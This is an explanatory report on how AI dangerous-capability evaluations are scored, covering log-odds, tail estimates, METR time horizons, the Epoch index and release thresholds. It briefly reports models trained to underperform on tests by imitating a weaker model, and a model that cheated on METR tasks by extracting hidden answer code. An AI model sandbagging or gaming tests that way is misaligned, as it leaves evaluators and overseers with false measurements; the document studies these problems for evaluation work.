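An evaluator who can't see log-probabilities can estimate the margin by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the model answers B in 60 samples and the correct C in 20, the estimated margin is ln(20/60), or −1.10. This works only if both answers appear reasonably often. An answer with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would require tens of thousands of samples, as would measuring a similarly low pass rate.

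Even full access to logits doesn't rule out deliberate underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes models trained to underperform on tests by imitating the logits of a weaker model.

### How a few questions can dominate an average

An average of unbounded values can depend heavily on a few extreme ones. If a model has a margin of +0.2 on 99 questions and −20 on one, it answers 99% of the questions correctly, but its average margin is slightly below zero.

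The Brier score and the logarithmic score are two common scores for probabilities, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is based on squared differences and can't exceed 2 on any question. The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the correct answer, and it has no upper limit.

Suppose model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 on 99 of 100 questions and does badly on the other one. Model B gives it 0.85 on all 100. On every question, the remaining probability is on a single wrong option.

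| Model | Probability on the last question | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 | 0.0394 | 0.150 |
| A | 1 in a million | 0.0398 | 0.242 |
| A | 1 in a trillion | 0.0398 | 0.381 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.0450 | 0.163 |

Model A has the better Brier score in every row. On the logarithmic score, it beats model B if the last probability is 1 in 100 and loses if it is 1 in a million. This one question out of 100 reverses the ranking, although both versions of model A would almost always get it wrong on a single attempt.

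The Brier score is still the wrong choice for some evaluations. An attacker who makes 300 attempts and can recognise a correct answer would very probably get one if each attempt had a 1 in 100 chance of success, but would have only about a 0.03% chance of getting one if each had a 1 in a million chance. The logarithmic score reflects this difference, while the Brier score barely changes. But a further drop to 1 in a trillion makes no practical difference to any attacker, and it raises the logarithmic score by even more.

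A sensible compromise is to set a minimum probability before the test, based on how many attempts an attacker could make, and treat all probabilities below it as equal. For margins, the evaluator can report the median and spread as well as the average, and list the questions with the most extreme values. A very large negative margin may come from a wrong answer key or a formatting error, so those questions are worth reading.

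### Rare, extreme scores

Evaluators sometimes want to study extreme scores, since a model's worst answers may matter more than its average ones. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested the tail index, which describes how quickly scores become rarer as they get more extreme. A positive index means a heavy tail, where extreme scores are more common than an exponential decline would predict. An index near zero means a light tail, and a negative index means the scores have an upper limit.

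Zhou gave 30,000 prompts to each of four open models and used a classifier to rate the toxicity of their answers from 0 to 1. Because ratings can't go above 1, their distribution can't have a truly heavy tail. Yet the tail index for the top 5% of ratings was between 0.91 and 1.21 for all four models, which would normally suggest a very heavy tail. A statistical test showed that the fitted curve didn't match the data for three of the models.

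The cause was the bounded scale. The classifier gave similar ratings near 1 to a wide range of toxic answers, which distorted the shape of the tail. Zhou converted the ratings to log-odds and refitted the curve to the top 1%. The index was then between −0.18 and 0.00, and the curve matched the data for all four models. The cutoff changed along with the scale, so the two sets of figures aren't perfectly comparable. For one model, though, Zhou gives both results at the top 1%, and changing the scale alone moved the index from −1.01 to −0.18.

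After the conversion, Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five cutoffs, from the top 5% to the top 1%, looking for two models with similar average and worst-case toxicity but different tail indices. Only one pair met the criteria, and only at the top 3%. One model's index happened to be unusually high there, and it varied so much between cutoffs that Zhou rejected the result. A researcher who tested only that cutoff could have reported the result as a finding.

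Small samples caused a similar false alarm. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

An unbounded score didn't solve everything either. When Zhou rescored the same answers by how improbable their tokens were under another language model, a measure with no upper limit, the fitted curve didn't match the data for any of the models. The study covers only toxicity ratings and four fairly small models, but its precautions apply more widely. An evaluator should choose the scale and cutoff before seeing the results, then check whether nearby cutoffs give the same answer.

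Jones and colleagues forecast rare dangerous answers by fitting a line to only the ten highest scores, so these forecasts also need to be checked with other cutoffs, such as the top five or top twenty. If those give a very different forecast, a developer shouldn't base a release decision on the line through the top ten.

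## What can replace pass rates for long tasks done by agents?

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as running commands, reading the output and trying again. Most tests of hacking and other autonomous harms are agent tasks, and logit margins don't apply to them directly. A break-in can take thousands of tokens and succeed in many ways, so no single token is the right answer. Evaluators have instead tried to estimate small chances of success from partial progress, or to measure how long or how hard a task a model can manage.

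### Estimating the chance of a success that never happens

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate small chances of success. When a model never completed a task, they used three other methods in turn.

They began with milestones, which are subtasks that mark progress through the task in a fixed order. For each milestone, the evaluator runs repeated trials that start as if the model had already reached the earlier ones, then multiplies the success rates:

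P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given milestone 1) × …

Suppose a task has two milestones and a model reaches each 5% of the time, for an overall success rate of 0.25%. A hundred full attempts have a 78% chance of producing no successes. With similar effort, evaluators could run a hundred trials of each milestone and expect about five successes at each. The variance of the estimated overall success rate would be about 9.5 times lower.

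The formula assumes that the milestones are the only route to success. Researchers later tested this assumption on ten small agent tasks, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. When they counted only runs that passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate on nine of the ten tasks. But an attacker cares only about the final result. When the researchers graded only that, the real success rate was above the method's 97.5% upper limit on seven tasks. On a scavenger hunt through folders of puzzles, the milestones implied a success rate of 39%, but the model succeeded 79% of the time. Models skipped steps, guessed answers or took unplanned routes.

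The estimate also depends on where each trial starts. On the hardest task, the model followed the milestones to the end in 1% of runs. The estimate of this rate was 0.1% when trials continued from the model's own earlier work, which was often poor, and 4.3% when the second milestone started from a human-written solution.

If a model never got past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N. At each step the model generates N actions, ranked from most to least probable, and a human expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the action in position i counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits of help, so position 1 counts as 1 bit and position 10 as 6.8. The estimated chance of success is the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps.

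Each step counts as at least 1 bit, even when the model's first choice is perfect, and each bit halves the estimated success rate. A task with ten trivial steps therefore can't score above 1 in 1,024. In the later check, one task asked the model to submit the number 1 and keep doubling it. The model succeeded 96% of the time, but expert best-of-N estimated its success rate at 0.4%. The researchers proposed instead having the expert count how many of the N actions at each step would make progress, then multiplying those shares across steps. This gave 98% on the doubling task, but only 24% on a chemistry calculation where the model's final answer was right 91% of the time.

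The last method takes a human-written solution and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to each of its tokens. The logarithm of this product has no lower limit, so it can show progress long before the model succeeds. But the product greatly underestimates the model's chance of success, because it counts only one exact wording of one solution. If a model gives each token of a 500-token solution a probability of 0.9, the product is about 1 in 10^23, though the model might regularly solve the task in other ways.

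All three methods tend to underestimate capability, so they are poor tools for ruling out a dangerous one. Milestones are most defensible when there is really only one way to do the task, such as by downloading wallet software, creating a Bitcoin wallet and generating an address.

### METR's case for an evenly spaced score

In an example protocol from March 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed replacing the fraction of tasks passed with a score that is continuous and "evenly-spaced", meaning that equal steps on it should represent equal steps in dangerous capability. METR wanted this kind of score so that developers could forecast it from training compute, express a safety buffer in its units, and see how close they were to needing new safeguards.

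The protocol sorts tasks by how long they take a person. Level L contains tasks of 4^L to 4^(L+1) minutes, so each level covers tasks four times as long as the one below. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get a total L, and converts the total to hours:

horizon in hours = 4^L / 60

The table shows three of METR's example profiles.

| Level | Human time | Model A | Model B | Model C |
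|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–4 minutes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4–15 minutes | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 15–60 minutes | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1–4 hours | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4–16 hours | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16–64 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 64–256 hours | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total L | | 3.34 | 4.47 | 3.7 |
| Horizon | | 1.7 hours | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

For model A, the rates sum to 3.34, and 4^3.34 is about 102 minutes, or 1.7 hours. METR describes the horizon as the length at which failures on easier levels balance successes on harder ones.

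This score depends less on the evaluator's choice of tasks than a pass rate does. With ten tasks at each level, model A would pass about 48% of them. Adding 70 more tasks of a few minutes each would raise its pass rate to 74%, but its total would still be 3.34 because each level keeps the same weight. Developers could therefore add tasks without resetting all their thresholds.

Models B and C show that offsetting effects can occur here too. Model C has a third of model B's horizon, yet it is the only model that ever completes the longest tasks. METR's example of a task at the top level is finding a vulnerability in a network, writing a worm to exploit it and turning the network into a botnet (a group of hijacked computers). For an attacker who can retry, model C may be more dangerous. METR tells evaluators to check for profiles like model C's, since success should approach 100% as tasks get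 easier.

The score also has a ceiling on any given set of tasks. A model that passes every task gets a total of 7 and a horizon of 273 hours, and it can't score higher until someone writes tasks for level 8 of the scale (level 7 in METR's numbering).

METR acknowledged that human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a model, or how much the task matters for risk. It also acknowledged that it hadn't tested whether the protocol's score rises smoothly with compute.

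### Reading a time horizon off a curve

In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues replaced the levels with a fitted curve. They timed skilled people on software and reasoning tasks, and found that human time was a strong predictor of whether a model would succeed. The course notes *METR Time Horizons and External Capability Evaluation* set out the procedure:

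1. Run the model on each task and record success or failure.
2. Fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
3. Read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−b × (log2(horizon) − log2(task length))))

where b is how steeply success falls each time tasks double in length. This is the ability equation with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability, except that difficulty comes from timing people and not from the models' results.

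An evaluator who wants more reliability can read the same curve at 80%. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, close to the published figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The formula then simplifies to 16/(16 + t) for a task of t hours, so the model would succeed on 94% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Depending on how much reliability a task requires, the same model's horizon could be two working days (at 50%) or only about ten minutes (at 99%).

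METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, in human time, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. The model may take much more or less time than a human. The human times are probably longer than an expert would need for familiar work, because METR's testers come to each task with little context. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.

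The measured growth in horizons depends on the tasks used. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR, 2026). This raises the implied growth from tenfold to 17-fold a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend, but it still considers the new set an improvement.

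### Joining many tests on one scale

A time horizon needs human times for every task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, avoids this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many existing tests. It uses a version of the ability equation in which whole tests take the place of single items:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

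Epoch jointly estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each test. Models that took more than one test link the tests to each other, so scores on the index can keep rising after models saturate the older tests.

The equation does not fix the zero point or unit of the capability scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the estimated gap between those two models and has no meaning of its own in terms of tasks or harm.

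New tests can move every model on such a scale, because the whole fit changes. Suppose the raw estimates are 1.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2.0 for GPT-5 and 3.0 for a newer model. The newer model's index score is

130 + 20 × (3.0 − 1.0)/(2.0 − 1.0) = 170

If a new test then raises the estimate for GPT-5 to 2.1 without changing the others, the newer model's score falls to 166, even though that model hasn't changed. Comparisons over time should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

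*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's critique from November 2026, gives a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the 20 points between the two reference models represent a 16-fold increase in task length. The rule comes from models that METR had measured, so using it for stronger models means extrapolating.

Like any estimate of overall ability, the index can hide effects that offset each other. It is therefore more useful for noticing that a new model is much stronger in general and needs closer testing than for judging whether the model has a particular dangerous capability.

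### Running out of hard tasks

Neither score has a highest possible value, but both stop being informative when a model passes nearly all of the evaluator's tasks. The time horizon reached this point in 2026. METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

Those five tasks affect the horizon far more than the pass rate. Failing one lowers the pass rate by 0.4 percentage points but lowers the success rate among the longest tasks by 20 points, and those tasks largely determine where the curve falls to 50%. As with other ability estimates, the best-fitting horizon for a model that passed all 228 tasks would be infinite unless METR added assumptions about the curve's shape.

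METR warns that its results are becoming more sensitive to such assumptions as its tasks saturate. For example, its fitting method includes regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme curves, and METR (2026) reports finding a mistake in it. Fixing the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.

Cheating caused an even larger problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. Depending on how METR counted the cheating attempts, the model's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours.

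The largest of those figures is about 24 times the smallest, or 4.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, the choice of how to count cheating changed the result by as much as about 18 months of AI progress would. METR was right to show this difference rather than publish a single number. Cheating is also relevant to danger because finding and exploiting a flaw in a test environment is a hacking skill.

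Writing longer tasks raises the ceiling, but it is slow and expensive. Having three people attempt each of 20 tasks that take 40 hours would mean paying for 2,400 hours of skilled work, more than one person does in a year.

METR has recently responded to this in two ways. In METR (2026), it tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks, with ten working days of access to the model. The tasks included a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly, and a dataset of conceptual arguments. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and a few demanding tasks chosen for that question can be more informative than hundreds the model already passes.

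On 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements. METR added tasks that were more open-ended or would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. But models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises press coverage of the update.

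The open-ended tasks are limited in a different way, because someone has to judge the result, such as whether a proposed evaluation is useful. A longer software task can still have an automatic check. If most long tasks that are easy to score have automatic checks, extending the scale upwards will mostly extend it for that kind of work.

### Test hours and working hours

Data from inside AI companies suggest that agents' success rates depend heavily on the kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of software.

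METR's kind of curve can be drawn through those figures, taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours). This is a rough calculation from only two points per month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data:

| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

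In these data, agents became much more likely to complete long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length also became flatter. As a result, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon, the length of task agents could do reliably, hardly grew. Because either horizon alone would give a misleading picture of progress, evaluators could report the slope along with the horizon, or simply the success rate for each range of task lengths.

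Naam estimates that the 80% horizon for real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. He finds that 80% horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. He concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice.

Part of that gap comes from how people measured the tasks. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might do some of METR's tasks up to ten times faster than METR's testers, which would explain a good part of a 33-fold difference. Real tasks are also messier and often have no clear test of success. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, did Epoch's own work tasks to the standard Epoch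 would expect of an employee.

How reassuring this is depends on the threat. Hacking is often more like a test than much research work is, because an attacker knows at once whether a password works or a program has given access to a server, while the success of much research can't be checked quickly. For attacks of that kind, horizons from tasks with automatic checks may be a better guide than horizons from office work, though most test environments lack defenders who respond to the attack, as real ones do.

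### Do equal steps mean equal increases in danger?

METR wanted an evenly spaced score in 2024, and people now read both time horizons and the ECI as if they were evenly spaced. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "this model was a big leap" need an interval scale, on which one more unit always means the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis thinks no measure of AI capability has this property.

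If half the tasks in a test happen to need the same skill, a model that learns it will raise its pass rate by 50 points, while another model could improve much more broadly and gain only 10. The order of the models is usually more trustworthy than the gaps between their scores.

Some people who are wary of trend lines on benchmarks make an exception for time horizons, because an hour of skilled work means something outside the test. This is a fair reason to use hours as the unit, but it doesn't settle whether equal steps on a chart represent equal progress. Charts of time horizons use a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two is the same step as going from 100 to 200, and it isn't clear that the later doublings are as hard to achieve as the earlier ones. A model that could do everything people can do, however long the task, would have an infinite horizon. To get there, its horizon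 would have to grow faster and faster while its underlying skills improved by a finite amount.

This question affected how people read a METR report in November 2026. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that the pace refers to scores on well-specified tests and that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Naam reports that METR based the estimate on Anthropic's internal capability index, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times.

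"Twice as fast" compares two gains on different parts of a scale. Loftus's warning about memory experiments applies here, since spacing the scale's points differently could shrink the difference or remove it. If each index point above a certain level represented half as much improvement as a point below it, a pace that doubled at that level would not be an acceleration. The published interval covers statistical uncertainty, and there is no sign that it covers uncertainty about the spacing.

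Some evidence suggests that such speed-ups are not just a result of spacing. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, finds that horizons and the ECI both began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. Horizons went from growing about threefold a year to about tenfold, which is 2.1 times as many doublings. Uneven spacing is less likely to be the cause when two scales built in different ways speed up at the same point. But both rely on well-specified tests, so both could overstate progress if developers started training models more heavily on that kind of task.

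Even on a perfectly even scale of capability, equal steps wouldn't add equal amounts of danger. Suppose an attack would take a skilled person 20 hours, and the chance of success follows the earlier formula, horizon/(horizon + task length). The table shows how doubling the horizon changes that chance from three starting points.

| Change in 50% horizon | Chance of success in one attempt | Chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts |
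|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 hours | 5% to 9% | 39% to 61% |
| 16 to 32 hours | 44% to 62% | 99.7% to over 99.9% |
| 160 to 320 hours | 89% to 94% | Over 99.9% in both cases |

For an attacker with one attempt, the doubling from 16 to 32 hours matters most. For an attacker with ten, the doubling from one hour to two matters most, and by 16 hours there is almost no danger left to add from this attack. A longer attack would shift the whole pattern upwards. **Equal steps on a capability scale can therefore mean very unequal steps in danger, and which steps matter most depends on the attack and the attacker.**

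METR's protocol allowed for this by treating the score as an input to threat modelling, which estimates the level of capability a particular kind of harm requires. It also excluded some harms, such as people making a pathogen with the help of a model's advice. A model with a very short time horizon could provide that advice, and doubling the horizon might not make the advice any better.

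## When does the choice of score change a release decision?

Suppose a developer restricts any model that passes at least 80% of the tasks in a hacking test. The log-odds of 80% is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, so the developer would make the same decisions by restricting any model with log-odds of at least 1.39. A model that passes 79% of the tasks has log-odds of 1.32, and one that passes 81% has 1.45. Under either rule, the developer releases the first model and restricts the second.

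**Converting a pass rate and its cutoff to log-odds, an unbounded scale, can't change a decision that depends only on that score and cutoff**, because the conversion keeps all scores in the same order. The decision can change only when the rule also involves something else, such as an average over tasks, a safety buffer or the change since the last model.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a paper on how AI agents use stored information, records a bounded score (the probability of "yes") and an unbounded one (the log-odds) for yes-or-no judgements by language models. The probabilities cluster near 1, while the log-odds rank the judgements in the same order but make near-ties easier to distinguish. This helps when choosing a cutoff. Once the cutoff is fixed, finer scores may make little difference. For one model, at least 84% of the scores were at the lowest value the scoring method could record,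 and replacing those values with exact probabilities changed none of 120 decisions.

Margins of error are a small exception, because the usual approximate formula gives different results on the two scales. Suppose a model passes 35 of 50 tasks, and the developer will release it only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its pass rate is below 80%. The bound is 80.7% if calculated on the pass rate, which rules out release, but 79.5% if calculated on the log-odds and converted back, which allows it. An exact bound doesn't depend on the scale. A model with a true pass rate of 80% would pass 35 or fewer tasks 6.1% of the time, which is more than 5%, so the exact bound is just above 80% and the developer can't release the model.

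### Averages and routes to harm

An evaluator usually has to combine results from many tasks. A model that passes one task with probability 0.999 and another with probability 0.50 has a mean pass rate of 0.75, which is below the 80% cutoff. Its mean log-odds is 3.45, far above the 1.39 that corresponds to 80%. The developer would therefore release the model if it averaged pass rates and restrict it if it averaged log-odds.

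The mean log-odds can be less strict than the mean pass rate. A model that passes nine tasks with probability 0.90 and a tenth with probability 0.0001 has a mean pass rate of 81%, but its mean log-odds is only 1.06 because the nearly impossible task pulls the average down.

Which average is better depends on how the tasks lead to harm. The table compares the first model with one that passes each task with probability 0.75, assuming the two results are independent.

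| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing each task | 0.999 and 0.50 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| Mean pass rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean log-odds | 3.45 | 1.10 |
| Chance of success if either task is enough | 99.95% | 93.8% |
| Chance of success if both tasks are necessary | 50.0% | 56.3% |

If either task causes serious harm by itself, model A is more dangerous, because an attacker will choose the task it almost always completes. The mean log-odds ranks model A as more dangerous, but the mean pass rate does not. If an attack needs both tasks, model B is more dangerous, and the mean log-odds ranks the two models in the wrong order. The mean pass rate suits harms that add up across tasks, such as many small frauds, because it is proportional to the expected number of successes.

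An evaluator who knows the route to harm can calculate the chance of success directly instead of averaging. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the chances of all the steps that must succeed, as the milestone method does. Where an attacker can choose between independent routes, they use

chance that at least one route works = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …

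In a biological attack, the attacker might have several ways to obtain a material. If there are three independent routes and each works 20% of the time, the chance of getting past that step is 49%. An evaluator who treated it as a single step with a 20% chance would underestimate the whole attack's chance of success by more than half.

In a chain of steps, neither the pass rate nor the log-odds shows which improvement matters most. Suppose one model raises the chance of an easy step from 95% to 99%, and another raises the chance of a hard step from 1% to 5%. Both gains are 4 percentage points, or 1.65 units of log-odds. But the first makes the whole chain about 4% more likely to succeed, while the second makes it five times as likely. Anterola and colleagues therefore want evidence about the hardest steps. In biology, these steps mostly require physical work and hands-on skill, while many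 existing tests measure knowledge.

### Safety buffers

Developers may want to act before a model reaches the score they consider dangerous, in case the test has missed something or the next model improves quickly. Suppose a developer sets a safety buffer of ten percentage points for all its tests. The buffer equals 0.54 units of log-odds between 70% and 80%, but 1.21 units between 85% and 95%.

| Score thought to be dangerous | Action starts at, with a ten-point buffer | Action starts at, with a buffer of 0.54 in log-odds |
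|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 85% | 91.7% |

A model that scores 88% on the second test triggers action under the ten-point buffer but not under the log-odds buffer. The difference arises only because the developer applies the same buffer to tests with different danger levels. On a single test, starting action at 70% is the same rule as starting it at log-odds of 0.85.

The right scale depends on what the buffer is for. If it has to cover progress until the next round of testing, the developer should use the scale on which progress is steadiest. Suppose each new model gains about 0.6 in log-odds. A ten-point buffer below 80% then covers less than the gain from one new model, while a ten-point buffer below 95% covers the gain from about two. If the buffer has to allow for attackers who may have better prompts and tools than the evaluator, the developer needs to know how much better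 elicitation raises scores at that level.

### Rules about change and forecasts

Some rules compare a new model with an earlier one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice, describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower than one that a developer has already judged safe to release. Meta's comparison of its coding model with open models was similar. Such a rule depends only on the order of the scores on each test, so the scale doesn't matter. The scale matters when a rule specifies how much higher the new model may score or how fast scores may rise.

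Anterola and colleagues propose a rule of the second kind for models that speed up AI research. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as a fixed past trend for at least three months:

rate of progress = (new score − earlier score) / time between the two releases

This rule was chosen to fit thresholds that companies had already written. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's refers to twice the expected rate. Twice the usual rate for a year yields 12 extra months of progress. Five times the usual rate for three months also yields 12, because each month adds four extra months of progress.

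The Epoch Capabilities Index, or a version of it, is used to measure progress. On Anthropic's version, Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a rate of 43.6 points a year. This was 2.66 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, but it didn't cross the threshold because it amounted to about seven extra months of progress rather than 12.

The same rule could never trigger on a pass rate that is already high. Suppose models improved from 70% to 80% in the baseline year. Improving at five times that rate for three months would add 12.5 points, but a model at 90% can gain only 10. In log-odds, the required gain is 0.67, which would take a model from 90% to 94.6%.

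The choice between two unbounded scores can also change a release decision. If a time horizon grew from one hour to two in the baseline year and from 16 hours to 32 in a later year, it grew 16 times as fast in hours but no faster in doublings. A rule triggered by faster growth than in the baseline year would therefore apply if growth were measured in hours but not if it were measured in doublings. Anterola and colleagues recommend taking the logarithm of any score that grows exponentially.

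Forecasts depend on the scale in the same way. If the last two models scored 70% and 80%, a straight line through the pass rates predicts 90% for the next one, while a straight line through the log-odds predicts 87%. A developer that must have new safeguards ready for any model expected to reach 90% would need to prepare them now under the first forecast but not under the second. The line through the pass rates must fail at some point, because it would eventually predict more than 100%. The line through the log-odds could also be wrong, because some abilities appear suddenly on any scale.

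A rule based on past progress also responds late, because the gains that produced a new model came before that model could help with research. Any speed-up the model causes appears only in its successors. Companies may also be slow to notice a speed-up. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admitted it hasn't always identified a significant acceleration immediately.

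### When the test is saturated

If a model passes all 50 tasks in a test, the 95% lower bound on its pass rate is 94%. That is enough to conclude that its pass rate is above an 80% cutoff, but not to determine whether the model has crossed a capability threshold that describes something harder than any task in the test.

In that situation the developer can't tell whether the model has crossed the threshold. Converting the score to log-odds won't help, because every perfect score becomes infinite. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its Astra model, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company reached a verdict by gathering more evidence and running further evaluations.

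Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem by excluding saturated tests when they choose indicators of danger. They rejected Cybench, the hacking test that Meta used, because scores had reached about 93%. Their main indicator is TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The best models completed 22 steps on average. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends tests that still separate new models from old ones.

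### Unstable verdicts near a cutoff

Even on an unsaturated test, a model close to the cutoff can get either verdict by chance. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, studied this problem in manufacturing. A factory measures a sample of parts and calculates a capability index, which shows how comfortably its production stays within the specified limits. It often approves a process if the index is at least 1.33. For large samples, Jiang and Yang show that

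chance of approval ≈ Φ(√n × (true index − cutoff) / σ)

Here n is the number of measurements, σ describes how noisy the estimate is, and Φ(x) is the chance that a value from a standard bell curve falls below x. If the true index equals the cutoff, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of approval is one half, no matter how many parts the factory measures.

With 32 measurements and a true index within 0.05 of the cutoff, the verdict is wrong more than 30% of the time. These errors soon disappear as the true index moves further from the cutoff. Jiang and Yang resampled real measurements of 880 dimensions of manufactured parts. The verdict practically never changed for most dimensions, but for 7.8% of them it reversed in more than a fifth of the resamples.

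The same thing happens with pass rates. Suppose a test has 100 tasks and the developer restricts any model that scores at least 80%. A model with a true pass rate of 83% will score below 80% about 17% of the time, and the developer will then release it. A model with a true pass rate of 77% will score 80% or more about 28% of the time, and the developer will then restrict it. With 1,000 tasks, each error happens about 1% of the time.

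Switching to log-odds doesn't help, because it stretches the noise along with the distance from the cutoff. A score that uses more information can narrow the range of models with unstable verdicts, but it can't remove the uncertainty at the cutoff. Other unbounded scores have the same problem. Anterola and colleagues describe trials in which one of Anthropic's models raised participants' scores on a biology task by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the trials couldn't show whether the true effect was above or below 2.

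One remedy is a safety margin that depends on the sample size. In the factory example with 32 measurements, Jiang and Yang raise the required index from 1.33 to 1.62, so that a process whose true index is 1.33 has only about a 5% chance of approval. For a dangerous capability, the developer should lower the cutoff instead. To have about a 95% chance of catching a model whose true pass rate is 80%, it should act when the measured pass rate reaches about 65% on a test with 20 tasks, 73% with 100 tasks and 78% with 1,000. A fixed ten-point buffer would be too small for the 20-task test, but would leave room for weak elicitation on the 1,000-task test.

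Another remedy is to report the probability that the true value lies on the wrong side of the cutoff, as *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) does for factories. For a model that passes 77 of 100 tasks, the same calculation gives about a 24% chance that its true pass rate is above 80%. The developer then has to choose openly what probability it will accept.

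An evaluator can also allow a third verdict, "undecided". *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, decides that models pass or fail only if the leading model's whole confidence interval is on one side of the cutoff. That model answered 127 of 137 questions correctly, with an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the verdict is undecided at a cutoff of either 90% or 95%. At 95%, two fewer correct answers would have changed it to a fail, so a couple of mistakes in the answer key could change the verdict.

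### From a score to an estimate of harm

A cutoff also needs a reason to be where it is. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that puts an upper bound on how badly a model could score on some measure of risk in a particular deployment. It usually has four steps:

1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of backdoors (hidden security holes) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
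2. Build a test task that resembles the dangerous one or includes its easier parts.
3. Use elicitation to find the best performance the model could achieve on that task.
4. Extrapolate from the test result to a bound on the measure of risk.

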